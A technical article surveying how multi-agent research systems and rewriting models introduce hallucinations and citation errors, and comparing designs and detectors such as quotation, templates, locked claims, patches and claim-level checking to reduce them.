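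| Insufficient citations | The sentence has citations, but they don't cover everything it uses. | A sentence cited PwC's announcement of a $1 billion investment in AI, but its figure of 0.5% of annual fee income came from elsewhere. |

A model, GPT-5 mini, first looks for passages in the inputs that together support the sentence. If it finds too little, the sentence is a hallucination. Otherwise it sets aside the passages without citations and asks whether the rest are enough. Finally, it keeps only passages whose citations also appear on the sentence. With C_σ for the citations of a passage σ and C_s for those of the sentence, the condition is

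C_σ ⊆ C_s

If these passages still support the sentence, it passes.

The researchers sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each of 20 research questions and left out sentences that needed no citation. For word-for-word extracts, they checked only whether the original page supported them, since a passage taken out of context can be misleading.

| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
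| Extract passages word for word | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarise search results | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Write research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Plan the report | 22.0% | – | – |
| Draft the chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Produce the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The row for search results has the clearest evidence about merging. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarise one page at a time, and their error rates were 0.9% and 14.9%. AI-Q uses a search service that writes one summary of up to three pages, and 62.0% of the sampled sentences had an error. The comparison isn't controlled, because the three systems use different models for this task, and the gap between the two single-page summarisers shows that the model matters too. But no agent that worked from a single page had an error rate above 15%, and all the others had error rates of at least 16.8%.

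The types of error differed too. Hallucinations made up 79% of the AI-Q researcher's errors but 31% of its orchestrator's. They therefore affected about 56% of the researcher's sampled sentences and 10% of the orchestrator's. In MS-Agent, 92% of the researcher's sampled errors were hallucinations, compared with none of the orchestrator's. The orchestrators in these two systems run on stronger models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5, which may explain the difference. TrajectoryKit uses one small model (about 20 billion parameters) for every role, and most errors at every stage were hallucinations.

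These rates are approximate. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, the method's labels matched the labels human annotators agreed on 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two annotators working separately also disagreed on some sentences, with a kappa of 0.71. Some of the mismatches may only be about the type of error. The standard is also strict, because a sentence with one unsupported detail counts as a hallucination.

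### Errors in the final reports

An agent's error rate doesn't show how many of its errors reach the reader, because later agents use only some of its output. Hirsch and colleagues therefore also took sentences in the final reports that their citations didn't support, and traced each error back to the agent where it began.

Citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed them in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began at the orchestrator and 14.8% at the researcher. Hallucinations made up about 31% of all the errors and 30% of the orchestrator's, and the rest were citation faults.

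The backward search stops at the first agent that fails its test. A sentence that rests on a faulty note and also has a new error from the orchestrator counts only against the orchestrator, so the 84.7% understates how many faulty notes were involved. It is still the relevant figure for deciding whether to rely on a check of the notes. A perfect check could have approved every note behind those sentences and still missed the orchestrator's errors, because it would not have examined them.

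In MS-Agent, 52.6% of the errors began at the orchestrator and 47.4% at the reporter. Hallucinations made up only about 11% of the errors. Part of the problem was that the final report sometimes cited the ID numbers of internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. A program could repair many of these citations by replacing each number with the web addresses stored in the note. MS-Agent also records conflicts between sources, including how it resolved each one and which notes were involved, so someone could review those decisions.

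All of TrajectoryKit's errors began at the orchestrator, and 95% were hallucinations. It often attached a precise invented statistic to a real source that didn't contain it. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a general measure of quality, so this measure would be a poor substitute for checking the citations.

Some errors become harder to recognise as they pass through several agents. In one AI-Q run, the search summary included a claim that the US Space Force had committed to putting its tracking data into joint databases. None of the pages behind the summary mentioned this. The researcher repeated the claim in its note with links to real articles, and the orchestrator summarised the note accurately. The orchestrator's sentence agreed with its inputs and had citations, but the cited articles didn't support it.

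For the invented cloud procedure, the orchestrator instead reduced the detailed note to a general remark about scheduling limits on groups of machines. A reader could have caught the original error by trying one of the commands, but the vaguer version didn't include any.

### Two attempts to reduce the errors

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researchers' notes with word-for-word extracts from the pages the notes cited, which removed a rewriting step. The other added an instruction to the orchestrator not to use uncited information.

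| Version | Claims supported by their citations | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| With extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| With the added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised the share of supported claims by about five percentage points without lowering report quality. Each share has a standard error of three to four points, so the gains could be due to chance, though the comparison is somewhat more reliable than those errors suggest because every version was tested on the same questions. Even with these changes, about 30% of the claims lacked support from their citations.

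Getting a model to cite something is easier than getting it to cite everything it used. After the added instruction, sentences with no citation fell from 48% to 13% of the errors traced to the orchestrator. All citation faults fell only from 70% to 60% of those errors, because other citation faults took up a larger share.

### Links to pages that never existed

A citation can also link to a page that never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten systems from 2024 and 2025. If a link was dead and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, had no copy, they concluded that the page had probably never existed. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses fell into this group, depending on the system, though some may have been real pages that the archive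 missed.

Deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that used web search without a long research process. However, the first group had only two agents. Google's invented 13.3% of its links and supplied nearly three quarters of the group's total, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the simpler systems. This is weak evidence that long research runs in general invent more links.

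Dead links are much easier to fix than wrong ones. Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a program that tests web addresses, and let them correct their answers. Between 4.9% and 16.0% of the models' links were dead before the corrections, and less than 1% were dead afterward. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept giving links that the program had already rejected, and 7.5% of its links were dead at the end. The program tests only whether a page exists, so it would have accepted every article in the Space Force example.

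### Errors that spread through a research run

A research agent uses its early findings to decide what to search for next, so a mistake in an intermediate summary can affect later searches. Zhan, Fan and colleagues studied this in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) using DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 research questions. They reconstructed the visible steps of six agents, split those steps into claims and actions, and checked each claim against the pages the agent had retrieved.

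The researchers chose 75 of the questions because two other agents had hallucinated often when answering them. They altered the other 25 so that no correct answer existed. The results therefore show how agents fail on especially difficult questions, and error rates on ordinary questions should be lower.

Depending on the agent, 9.8% to 15.1% of claims had no support in the retrieved material, and another 7.5% to 21.4% had support there but not in the pages they cited. The two groups together made up 22% to 32% of an agent's claims. Wrong citations accounted for about a third of this total for OpenAI's agent and two thirds for one from Salesforce. A detector that compared claims with everything the agent had retrieved would pass all the wrongly cited claims.

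For the five agents whose planning was visible, only 0.2% to 1.8% of later actions depended directly on a hallucinated claim. These percentages cover only steps such as choosing the next search. To include errors that spread between claims, Zhan and colleagues linked an earlier error to a later one if the first entailed the second or if an action relied on it. Only three agents exposed enough of their work for this analysis. For those from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run.

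That is well above the 33% expected from an even spread, but some excess is unavoidable because an early error has more later steps to affect. The links are also only possible dependencies, since a model could make the same mistake twice without using its earlier text. Even so, a check on the finished report could correct a false sentence without recovering the searches that the agent skipped because of it.

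The study is also relevant to how agents handle conflicting sources. The researchers grouped passages with similar content. Among the quarter of groups most relevant to the question, the agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones, although small and large groups were almost equally relevant. All six agents ignored small groups more often than large ones. They also used much more of what they found early in a run than of what they found later.

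A correction is often a small group of this kind. If ten sites repeat a company's first estimate and one reports the revised figure, the agent is more likely to overlook the revision. If it does, its notes contain no conflict to resolve when it writes the report, and every claim in them can still match its source.

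## Limiting what the rewriter can alter

The rewriters in the preceding sections could change any word they received. A designer can limit this by having ordinary code copy parts of the checked input into the final text, so that the model writes only the rest. The copied parts meet the preservation condition by construction, so the input check still applies to them.

Copying only some of the claims still helps. Suppose code copies 25 of the brief's 40 claims unchanged, and the other 15 go through a rewriter that introduces errors into 2% of the claims it handles. If errors are independent, about 74% of briefs (0.98^15) will contain no errors, compared with 45% when the rewriter handles all 40 claims.

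### One sentence in three designs

Suppose a checked report on hospital hygiene contains this sentence:

> After the hospital changed its cleaning schedule, infections on Ward 6 fell to 12 a month.

The table shows what could still happen to it if the rewriter makes a mistake.

| Design | What the model writes | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Free rewriting | The whole sentence | A new cleaning schedule cut infections on Ward 6 to 21 a month. |
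| Locked values | Infections on {ward} rose to {monthly_cases} a month after the cleaning schedule changed. | Infections on Ward 6 rose to 12 a month after the cleaning schedule changed. |
| Quotation | "Sentence 8" | After the hospital changed its cleaning schedule, infections on Ward 6 fell to 12 a month. |

The free rewrite gets the number wrong and presents the new schedule as the cause of the fall. With locked values, code fills in the ward and the figure, so both are right, but the model still wrote "rose", the opposite of what happened. With quotation, the model only picks a sentence and code copies it, so every word is right. The quotation still makes the schedule look better than it should, though, if it omits a later statement in the report that half the ward's beds were empty that year.

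### Quotation and extraction

An extractive system builds its output entirely from passages of its input. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, describe one that answers questions from more than 100,000 research papers on language technology. A model marks the relevant stretches of text and the reader receives them word for word, so the system can't alter a finding, though it can miss one. On 100 question-passage pairs, the best model returned 45% of the words that annotators had marked as relevant, and 65% of the words it returned were relevant. A larger model whose prompt encouraged longer extracts returned 73% of the relevant words, but only 34% of the words it returned were relevant. The researchers did the annotation themselves and found it subjective, so some of these misses may be differences of opinion.

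Extraction also makes the text less fluent, because sentences from different papers don't join up well. And it rules out translation and simplification, where the reader needs different words.

The guarantee depends on code doing the copying. In a test for *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), models had to include a parent's own words in a child's education plan, but the prompt didn't tell them to copy exactly. 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotes appeared word for word in the interviews, compared with 95.0% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. The test covered just ten interviews, and some mismatches were only in punctuation.

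An explicit instruction to copy works well for some models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 questions from medical guidelines and support each claim with a verbatim quote. All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotes matched the guidelines, apart from small differences in formatting, but only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's did. A text search can catch the quotes that don't match. A safer pattern is Deterministic Quoting, which Matt Yeung named and the software developer Simon Willison describes on his blog. The system copies quotations directly from the source, so the model cannot reword them.

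### When an exact quotation misleads

The main objection to quotation is that an accurate sentence can mislead without its context. In a sample employee handbook from OpenAI's developer guide *Citation Formatting*, the first line allows employees to work remotely up to three days a week, and the second allows more days with a manager's approval. An employee who saw only the first line would think a fourth day was not allowed.

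A quotation can mislead out of context, but this is a narrower weakness than those of free rewriting. The quotation's figures, names and negations are intact, so the tester only has to check whether the surrounding text would change what a reader concludes. A program can help by showing the neighbouring sentences, since it has the quotation's exact position. To test a paraphrase, someone has to find the passages behind it and check every detail as well as the context.

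The test is less reliable when the missing context is far away, for example in an appendix or a later correction. Quoting whole paragraphs keeps nearby conditions attached, but makes the output longer. For citations, OpenAI recommends using a block of text, such as a contract paragraph, as the default unit. Blocks are usually easier for models to cite than line numbers, and they are more useful to readers than a link to a whole document.

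### Templates and symbolic references

A template is a sentence that a person writes once, with gaps for code to fill from a record:

> Infections on {ward} {fell or rose} to {monthly_cases} a month.

If code fills every gap, including the verb, the sentence is as accurate as the record. Traditional data-to-text systems worked this way. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* that well-made templates can strictly rule out hallucinations, but they note that templates take a lot of manual work, suit only one subject, and may sound robotic. A template also can't report anything its author didn't plan for. If the record comes from prose, a model or a person has to extract the fields, and the input check should cover those fields as well as the prose.

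Torroba Hennigen and colleagues developed SymGen to keep part of this guarantee without the manual work. The model writes its own sentences but puts a field name wherever a value should go, as in the second row of the hospital table. Code then replaces each name with the stored value.

In summaries of 20 basketball games, more than 99% of SymGen's references pointed to the right field. References added afterwards, by searching the finished text for matching values, were right less than half the time, because the same number can appear in several fields. By automatic measures, SymGen's biographies were generally about as good as ordinary ones, except when the weaker of two models had no examples to follow. Its basketball summaries were somewhat worse. In up to 4% of outputs, depending on the task and model, at least one reference failed and left a gap.

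SymGen's references also link each value to its place in the data. When 60 people looked for planted errors in the summaries, these links made them 20% faster but no more accurate. The planted errors were references to the wrong field, which produce a wrong number even when code copies the value exactly.

*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model can corrupt bibliographic records while it processes search results, so connecting the model to a database doesn't ensure accurate citations if the model retypes what it finds.

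### Locked numbers and names

Code can also check a value that the model writes, instead of inserting it. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a method from the World Bank in which the model tags each number with the ID of a record. Before the text appears on screen, a program compares the number with the record under a stated policy, which might require an exact match for a drug dose but allow rounding for economic growth. If the record has 5.7% for the Philippines' growth in 2024, a tagged "6%" passes only if the policy allows rounding to whole numbers. A number without a tag appears without a verification mark, even if it is correct.

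With t for the tagged number, c for the record and Π for the policy, the program gives a mark only if

R(t, c; Π) = 1

where R is the comparison. Nothing in R depends on the rest of the sentence, so "growth slowed to 5.7%" gets the mark even if growth sped up. Solatorio warns that readers may take the mark as a guarantee of the whole statement. The method also depends on the model tagging its numbers. If it often forgets to, most of the figures will have no mark.

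A program can lock names in the same way. In the cough-syrup translation, locked values would have kept the dose at 2.5 ml and the doctor's name as Weber, but would not have restored the missing "not" or the sentence about the refrigerator.

### Locking the whole claim

Preventing an error like "rose to" requires locking the direction along with the number. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a list of claims that a program prepares before the model writes anything. Each entry has its source, its numbers, its direction if it has one, and a limit on how strongly the text may state it. Code prints the numbers and directions, and the model writes only short linking passages.

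They compared this with several other designs on reports about a brain-scan study of obesity and on summaries of clinical trials. In their template design, the model chose which fields filled the gaps.

| Design | Overlap of numbers between repeated runs | Strong statements without a hedge, per report | Trial results reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 32.3% | 2.95 | 12.0% |
| Instruction to be faithful | 26.0% | 1.95 | 8.9% |
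| Template with fields chosen by the model | 61.1% | 2.25 | 14.3% |
| Locked claims | 98.5% | 0.75 | 0% |

The first two columns of figures are for the brain-scan reports. In those reports, every number from the template design had a match in the evidence. But in the clinical trials, the same design reversed 17 of the 119 results whose direction reviewers could determine. It did no better there than free writing, because the model still chose what to put in the template's gaps.

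The 0% for locked claims is close to what the design guarantees, because the program had the correct direction for each trial in its data and put it into the text. The reviewed reports covered only 30 trials, with four reports per trial for each design, so the template's 17 reversals could come from as few as five trials. Fan and colleagues left out trials with no significant difference, which would need wording that doesn't imply the treatment worked.

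The obesity study shows why the strength of the wording matters too. In one set of participants, 10,041 brain connections differed between obese people and people of normal weight. After the researchers adjusted for body mass index, which they had used to define the two groups, only eight differed. A report that gave only the first number would be accurate but could mislead readers. The locked claim includes both numbers and a ban on phrases such as "independent obesity effect".

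Most of the work is in preparation. Someone has to define the types of claim, list the people or things they can be about, and write rules for risky wording, and much of this has to be repeated for a new field. In the brain-scan test, the median report took 77 seconds, compared with 112 for free writing, and the model read about 40% fewer tokens.

### Patches in place of full regeneration

If a checked text needs only a few changes, the rewriter can produce a *patch*, an instruction to replace one passage with another, instead of writing the whole text out again. Code then applies the patch to the stored text and leaves every character outside it unchanged. If a patch rewrites three of the brief's 40 claims and the rewriter introduces errors into 2% of the claims it rewrites, there is a 94% chance that the brief contains no errors. A program can reject any patch that touches a protected passage,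 and a reviewer can read just the changes.

But patching doesn't ensure that the new wording is consistent with the text it leaves unchanged. A patch might correct the number of leaks from 14 to 17 in one paragraph and leave 14 in the summary. A translation or a full plain-language edit changes nearly every sentence, so patching helps little there.

Patching preserves errors as well as correct statements. *Beyond Memory* (Saboia Moreira and Sweet, 2026) describes a shared wiki that people and AI agents amend instead of rewriting, logging every change. Before saving a page, an agent must confirm that each measured number comes from a program's actual output. In one project, two experiments had supposedly answered all 20 of their test questions. An audit reduced the totals to 14 and 12, and a later fix raised both to 18. The wiki kept a record of the earlier mistakes, which a full rewrite could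 easily have dropped.

Evidence on whether models preserve more when they patch is indirect. Fan and colleagues tested a design in which a model drafted a report, checked it and then rewrote it. These reports had more numbers without a match in the evidence than freely written ones, and the researchers blame the rewriting step for adding content. In DELEGATE-52, however, the four models given file and code tools lost slightly more content with the tools than without them. A team considering patches should therefore test both patching and full rewriting on its own documents.

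### Choosing the passages first

A looser design fixes the evidence for each sentence but not the wording. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, divide the work into three steps:

1. The model picks out relevant passages, and code drops any that it can't find in the source.
2. The model groups the passages and puts the groups in order, with one group for each planned sentence.
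3. The model writes one sentence at a time from its group of passages and the sentences before it.

Each sentence therefore comes with its own short list of evidence. In question answering, a classifier judged that the citations supported 79% of the sentences, compared with 50% for the usual method, in which the model writes and cites in one step. In summaries of several documents, the new method scored 80% and the usual method 89%. That second comparison is a little unfair to the new method, which cited only 93 tokens per sentence, while the usual method cited about 840. A longer passage is more likely to contain the support, but a reader has to search through it.

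This design doesn't stop the model from writing "rose" when its passage has "fell". It also takes several model calls, and a bad selection in the first step leaves the writer without the facts it needs. In a similar change, giving AI-Q's report writer extracts instead of notes brought only a small and uncertain gain.

### Citation features from model providers

Anthropic and OpenAI both document ways for a model to cite passages as it writes. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, code splits a document into sentences, Claude attaches pointers to them as it answers, and code then turns each pointer into the exact text. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic guarantees that the pointers are valid, so a citation can't contain an invented passage. But when a developer uses the feature to extract particular values from a document, some values may lack citations, and Anthropic advises checking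 for missing ones. OpenAI has the model write a source ID, which the developer's code must look up and validate.

A valid pointer doesn't mean that the passage supports the sentence beside it. The medical study by Zhang and colleagues found a wide gap between the two, although its models wrote out their quotes instead of using these features. Claude Opus 5 gave a verified quote for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. In one answer, Claude recommended a daily dose of aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. Its quote covered the dose and the purpose but not the starting week.

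Most of the missing support was in the material the models had already read. When a second model searched the same guideline sections for support, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. The usual fault was therefore quoting too little, which is less serious than inventing a recommendation. Some claims, though, were worded wrongly, as when a model changed "should" to "must". Telling the models to quote support for every point helped most of them, but some claims still lacked full support.

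### Free rewriting under instruction

Free rewriting is the easiest design to build and usually the most fluent. It can handle any content and style, but nothing in the design guarantees that the meaning is preserved. In the clinical-trial test, the instruction to be faithful lowered the rate of reversed results only from 12.0% to 8.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Training can help more, at least for small models. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) trained models to favour an accurate summary over one with planted errors. On a faithfulness score with a maximum of 1, a model with half a billion parameters improved from 0.72 to 0.77, and one with seven billion improved from 0.95 to 0.96. A better score means fewer errors on average, but readers can't use it to tell which sentences in a given summary are accurate.

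A pipeline can use different designs for different parts of a document. In a patient leaflet, code could copy the dosing instructions and insert the clinic's phone number, while the model freely writes the explanation of the illness. For a leaflet in another language, code could copy the instructions from a set of translations approved by a pharmacist, so the rewriter couldn't change 2.5 ml to 25 ml.

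## Checking the rewritten text and correcting it

Any sentence that a model worded itself needs a check after the rewriting, however good the input check was. A full check takes four steps:

1. Split the output into claims without changing what it says.
2. For each claim, find the passages in the reference text that bear on it.
3. Judge whether those passages support the claim.
4. Go through the reference text and look for important content that the output lacks.

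The *reference text* is the text the checker compares with the output. It can be the checked input or the source, and the choice affects which errors the check can find.

### Splitting the output into claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, which uses a language model to process a text sentence by sentence. The model first drops content that can't be verified, such as opinions, and then looks for sentences with more than one reading. Finally, it splits what is left into claims that make sense on their own, putting any context it had to infer in square brackets.

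One example in the Claimify paper is a sentence saying that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B. This could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the surrounding text says that A builds solar panels and B cuts farms' water use, most readers would choose the second reading, and Claimify uses it too. If the text only calls both companies environmental pioneers, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence. Depending on the model, this happened to between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences. A sentence like that in a finished brief should go to an editor, because readers will also disagree about what it means.

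In a test on answers from Microsoft's Copilot, 99% of Claimify's claims followed from the original sentence and its context. The claims covered 87.6% of the verifiable details, so about one detail in eight never reached the later steps. If errors are as common in the missed details as elsewhere, a detector that catches 80% of the errors in the details it receives would catch only 70% of the errors in the text.

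A splitter can also hide an error by correcting it. One of the summaries of the London mayoral story named a nonexistent "Zac Goldwin". The splitter might write the real candidate's name, "Goldsmith", in the extracted claim, which would then pass while the reader still saw "Goldwin". Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues (2025), in *HalluTree*, therefore instruct their splitter to preserve the original, including its mistakes. A program can help by checking that every name and number in a sentence reappears in its claims.

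Very fine splitting seems to help little. In *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model broke test statements into smaller facts before ten detectors judged them, and no detector's average score changed by more than about half a point. Most of those statements were already short. Checking longer summaries one sentence at a time does help. In *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), a commercial checker that combines three models caught 33 of 57 faulty claims about full-length news articles, while one of its models alone caught 21. Of the 15 claims that only the combined system judged correctly, eight depended on isolating one wrong detail in a multi-sentence summary. Splitting by sentence is therefore a sensible default. It also keeps together links such as "as part of its expansion into healthcare", which finer splitting can lose.

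### Judging support

If the reference text is short, the detector can read all of it. Otherwise a search has to pick out passages first, and if it misses the right one, a supported claim will look unsupported.

Some claims appear in the reference text almost word for word, while others must be inferred from it. If the waterworks report gives 14 leaks in 2025 and 9 in 2024, a detector can match "The plant had 14 leaks in 2025" directly, but "Leaks rose by five" needs a subtraction. HalluTree sends each direct claim to two small models and flags it only if neither finds support. For inferred claims, a larger model writes out the premises and checks each step. HalluTree's balanced accuracy, the average of its detection rate and the share of supported claims it passed, was 74.6% over five datasets. This fell to 67.2% when it treated every claim as direct and to 72.6% when it treated every claim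 as inferred.

*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) groups detectors by what they need to run:

- Entailment models are small models that judge whether one text supports another. They are cheap and can run on a team's own computers.
- A large model acting as judge reads the claim and the reference text under a prompt. It needs access to a strong model, and every check costs money.
- Sampling methods have the writer produce several versions and measure how far they agree, which multiplies the cost of writing.
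- Internal-state methods look at the writer's word probabilities or activations, which many providers don't expose.

The first two methods suit a rewriter better because they compare the output with an actual text. A sampling method would miss an error that the rewriter makes every time.

### Looking for omissions

Checking the claims in a text can't catch a fact that was left out, and asking a model whether anything is missing hardly works either. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of clinical notes that differed in one place, where the flawed note either had an added or altered statement or lacked a fact from the consultation. The team tried eight ways of having a model judge the notes against the transcript. On a scale where 50 is guessing, the judges scored 79 to 94 at ranking the flawed note lower when it had an addition or alteration,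 but only 50 to 63 when it had an omission. New wording, voting and automatic prompt optimisation didn't solve the problem.

Reversing the comparison helped. A model lists the facts in the transcript, then checks whether the note contains each one. Doing this in separate steps flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt describing the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, at roughly a tenth of the cost. Both are improvements, but most of the incomplete notes still passed. Neither method could detect that a fact from the transcript had been removed from its main place in the note if the note still mentioned it elsewhere. For example, an examination finding might be missing from the section where a doctor would look for it but still appear under the diagnosis.

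A translation should keep every claim, so a checker can go through all 40. For a summary, someone has to decide which facts matter. When two leading models graded the importance of the same clinical details, they agreed little more than by chance (a kappa of 0.18). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, although the models and details differed between the two trials. A team should therefore write down what must be kept, such as doses, warnings, conditions and negative results, before it runs the check.

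Past summaries can also supply the standard for checking a new one. Lin and Welch (2026) developed *OmitEHR*, which learns from old hospital summaries which sentences clinicians tend to keep, then flags any such sentences that a new summary doesn't cover. In a review of 25 admissions, at least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 of its flagged omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a pipeline of language models.

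Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tested indirectly whether a summary contains a given fact from its source. They changed the fact in the source, such as "three quarters of primary schools" to "two thirds", and measured how much this lowered the probability a model assigned to the unchanged summary. A large drop suggests that the summary contains the fact. On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, the method scored 0.76 to 0.83 on a ranking measure where guessing scores 0.5. But harmless rewording of the source also lowered the probability, and when they subtracted that effect, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.62. This is a serious weakness for checking a paraphrase, where nearly all the wording changes.

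### Exact comparisons

Ordinary code can compare some details more reliably than a model can. It extracts the numbers, dates and names from the reference text and the output, converts them to a common form, and lists any that appear only in the output. "3 April 2025" and "2025-04-03" then count as the same date, and the German "2,5 ml" matches "2.5 ml" but not "25 ml". For a translation, the code should also list values missing from the output.

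A mismatch between the numbers in the rewritten text and its source is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't prove the claim wrong. "Leaks rose by five" is true even though the waterworks report contains no five. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, a rule that compared numbers after the models had scored each claim caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. The models had probably caught the easier number errors already, but the result is still a good argument against letting such a rule delete claims by itself.

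Negations are harder to check because they take many forms. A program can count words such as "not", "no", "never", "without" and "unless", and flag a sentence if the count changes. This would catch the missing "not" in the cough-syrup translation, but it would also flag a correct change from "not safe" to "unsafe". It would miss a change from "researchers have not tested it in children" to "it does not work in children", because both contain one "not".

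A program can look up each reference's title in a bibliographic database, but a missing entry is only weak evidence that the reference is bad. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation checkers, models that flagged any reference a single database lacked caught 97% to 99% of the bad references but also flagged 43% to 48% of the good ones. A cautious rule-based program caught 82% of the bad references and flagged 5% of the good ones. In a separate comparison using identical lookups, flagging a reference only if every database lacked it cut the false alarm rate from 73% to 5%.

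### Checks for translations

A bilingual reviewer or model can compare a translation with its source claim by claim. Teams often rely on two checks that take less work.

*Quality estimation* uses a model to predict the grade a human annotator would give a translation, based on the translation and its source. The scores are useful for ranking passages so that reviewers can start with the worst. But a high score doesn't show that every claim survived, and Kanojia and colleagues found that it doesn't even show that the text is in the right language. A pipeline should therefore use separate checks to identify the output's language and to compare its numbers and negations with the source's.

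In *back-translation*, a model translates the output back into the original language so that someone who reads only that language can compare the two versions. Back-translating the faulty cough-syrup leaflet would expose some of its errors and hide others.

| Error in the English | Likely German after back-translation | Can a German reader spot it? |
|---|---|---|
| The "not" is missing | Nehmen Sie den Saft auf nüchternen Magen ein. | Yes, *nicht* is missing |
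| "25 ml" for 2.5 ml | 25 ml | Yes |
| No sentence about the refrigerator | No sentence about the refrigerator | Yes |
| "juice" for syrup | *Saft* | No, it is the original word |
| "Dr. Weaver" for Dr. Weber | Dr. Weaver, or Dr. Weber | Not if the model translates the surname again |

The second translation can undo an error, as it does with *Saft*. It can also remove information that the first one added. If a system translates "I bought" in an English product review into Russian with a verb that marks the writer as male or female, translating it back into English removes that information. A perfect translation may also come back in different words and raise a false alarm. When the two German versions differ in meaning, the error may be in the second translation. Back-translation is therefore best at finding missing sentences, wrong figures and lost negations, and poor at checking terms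 and names.

### Which text to compare with

Comparing the output with the checked input finds only the rewriter's errors, while comparing it with the source can also find errors that the input check missed. Checking against the source takes more time, however, and adds a search step that can fail. For the briefing drawn from fifty reports, the checked input is perhaps 1,000 words long, while the reports might total half a million.

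Suppose 1% of the brief's 40 claims, or 0.4 per brief, were already wrong when they passed the input check, and the rewriter makes another 0.8 wrong. Suppose also that the detector catches 80% of the errors visible to it, and that everything it catches is repaired. If the detector compares the rewritten text with the checked input, about 0.56 errors remain per brief, made up of all 0.4 inherited errors and 0.16 of the rewriter's. If it compares the text with the source instead, about 0.24 remain.

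The second figure is probably too optimistic if the same detector did the input check, because the inherited errors are then the kind it tends to miss. A different detector or a person would be more likely to find them.

A team can avoid much of the work by saving the source passages that the input check found for each claim. In the final comparison, the team can look at those passages first and search the rest of the source only when they aren't enough to judge the claim. If a claim doesn't match the checked input but the source supports it, the rewriter may have corrected an error in that input, and someone should correct the input too.

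An intermediate text can be a poor reference even when professionals wrote it. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 in one collection and 7.1 in the other. An AI-written note that agreed perfectly with the transcript would have appeared to contain errors when compared with the clinician's note.

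### How accurate detectors are

LLM-AggreFact is a public collection of statements that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a given document. By mid-November 2026, the best published detectors had a balanced accuracy of just under 80% on its 29,320 test claims, and the top five were within about one point of each other. GauntletScore, which its authors sell, reached 79.5%.

Balanced accuracy can hide large differences in the kind of mistake a detector makes. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) gave 495 LLM-AggreFact claims to GPT-6 Astra and to Jev, a commercial model that returns only a verdict and a probability. Astra's balanced accuracy was 73.8% and Jev's was 73.3%. But Jev passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while Astra passed 14.1% and wrongly flagged more of the supported ones. Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims, compared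 with about five cents for Jev.

| Detector | Tested on | Errors caught | Sound text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 29,320 claims | 77% | 18% |
| One of its models, used alone | The same claims | 67% | 11% |
| Jev | 495 claims | 77% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same 495 claims | 86% | 27% |
| FaithJudge | 599 summaries | 81% | 13% |

The false alarm rates for Jev and Astra are derived from other counts that Do Rosario and Atef report. They ran Astra with little reasoning, though a higher setting changed its score by only 0.3 points. FaithJudge had an easier task than the others because it was given annotated summaries of the same articles and the figures leave out the ambiguous cases.

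The small detectors that many pipelines use do somewhat worse. Tamber and colleagues tested several on four collections of summaries. Average balanced accuracy was 66% for the open version of HHEM, 74% for a seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck model, and 77% for GPT-4o with the best of three prompts. On the hard articles they used for FaithJudge, HHEM scored 53%, close to guessing, partly because researchers had chosen articles on which HHEM and other detectors disagreed.

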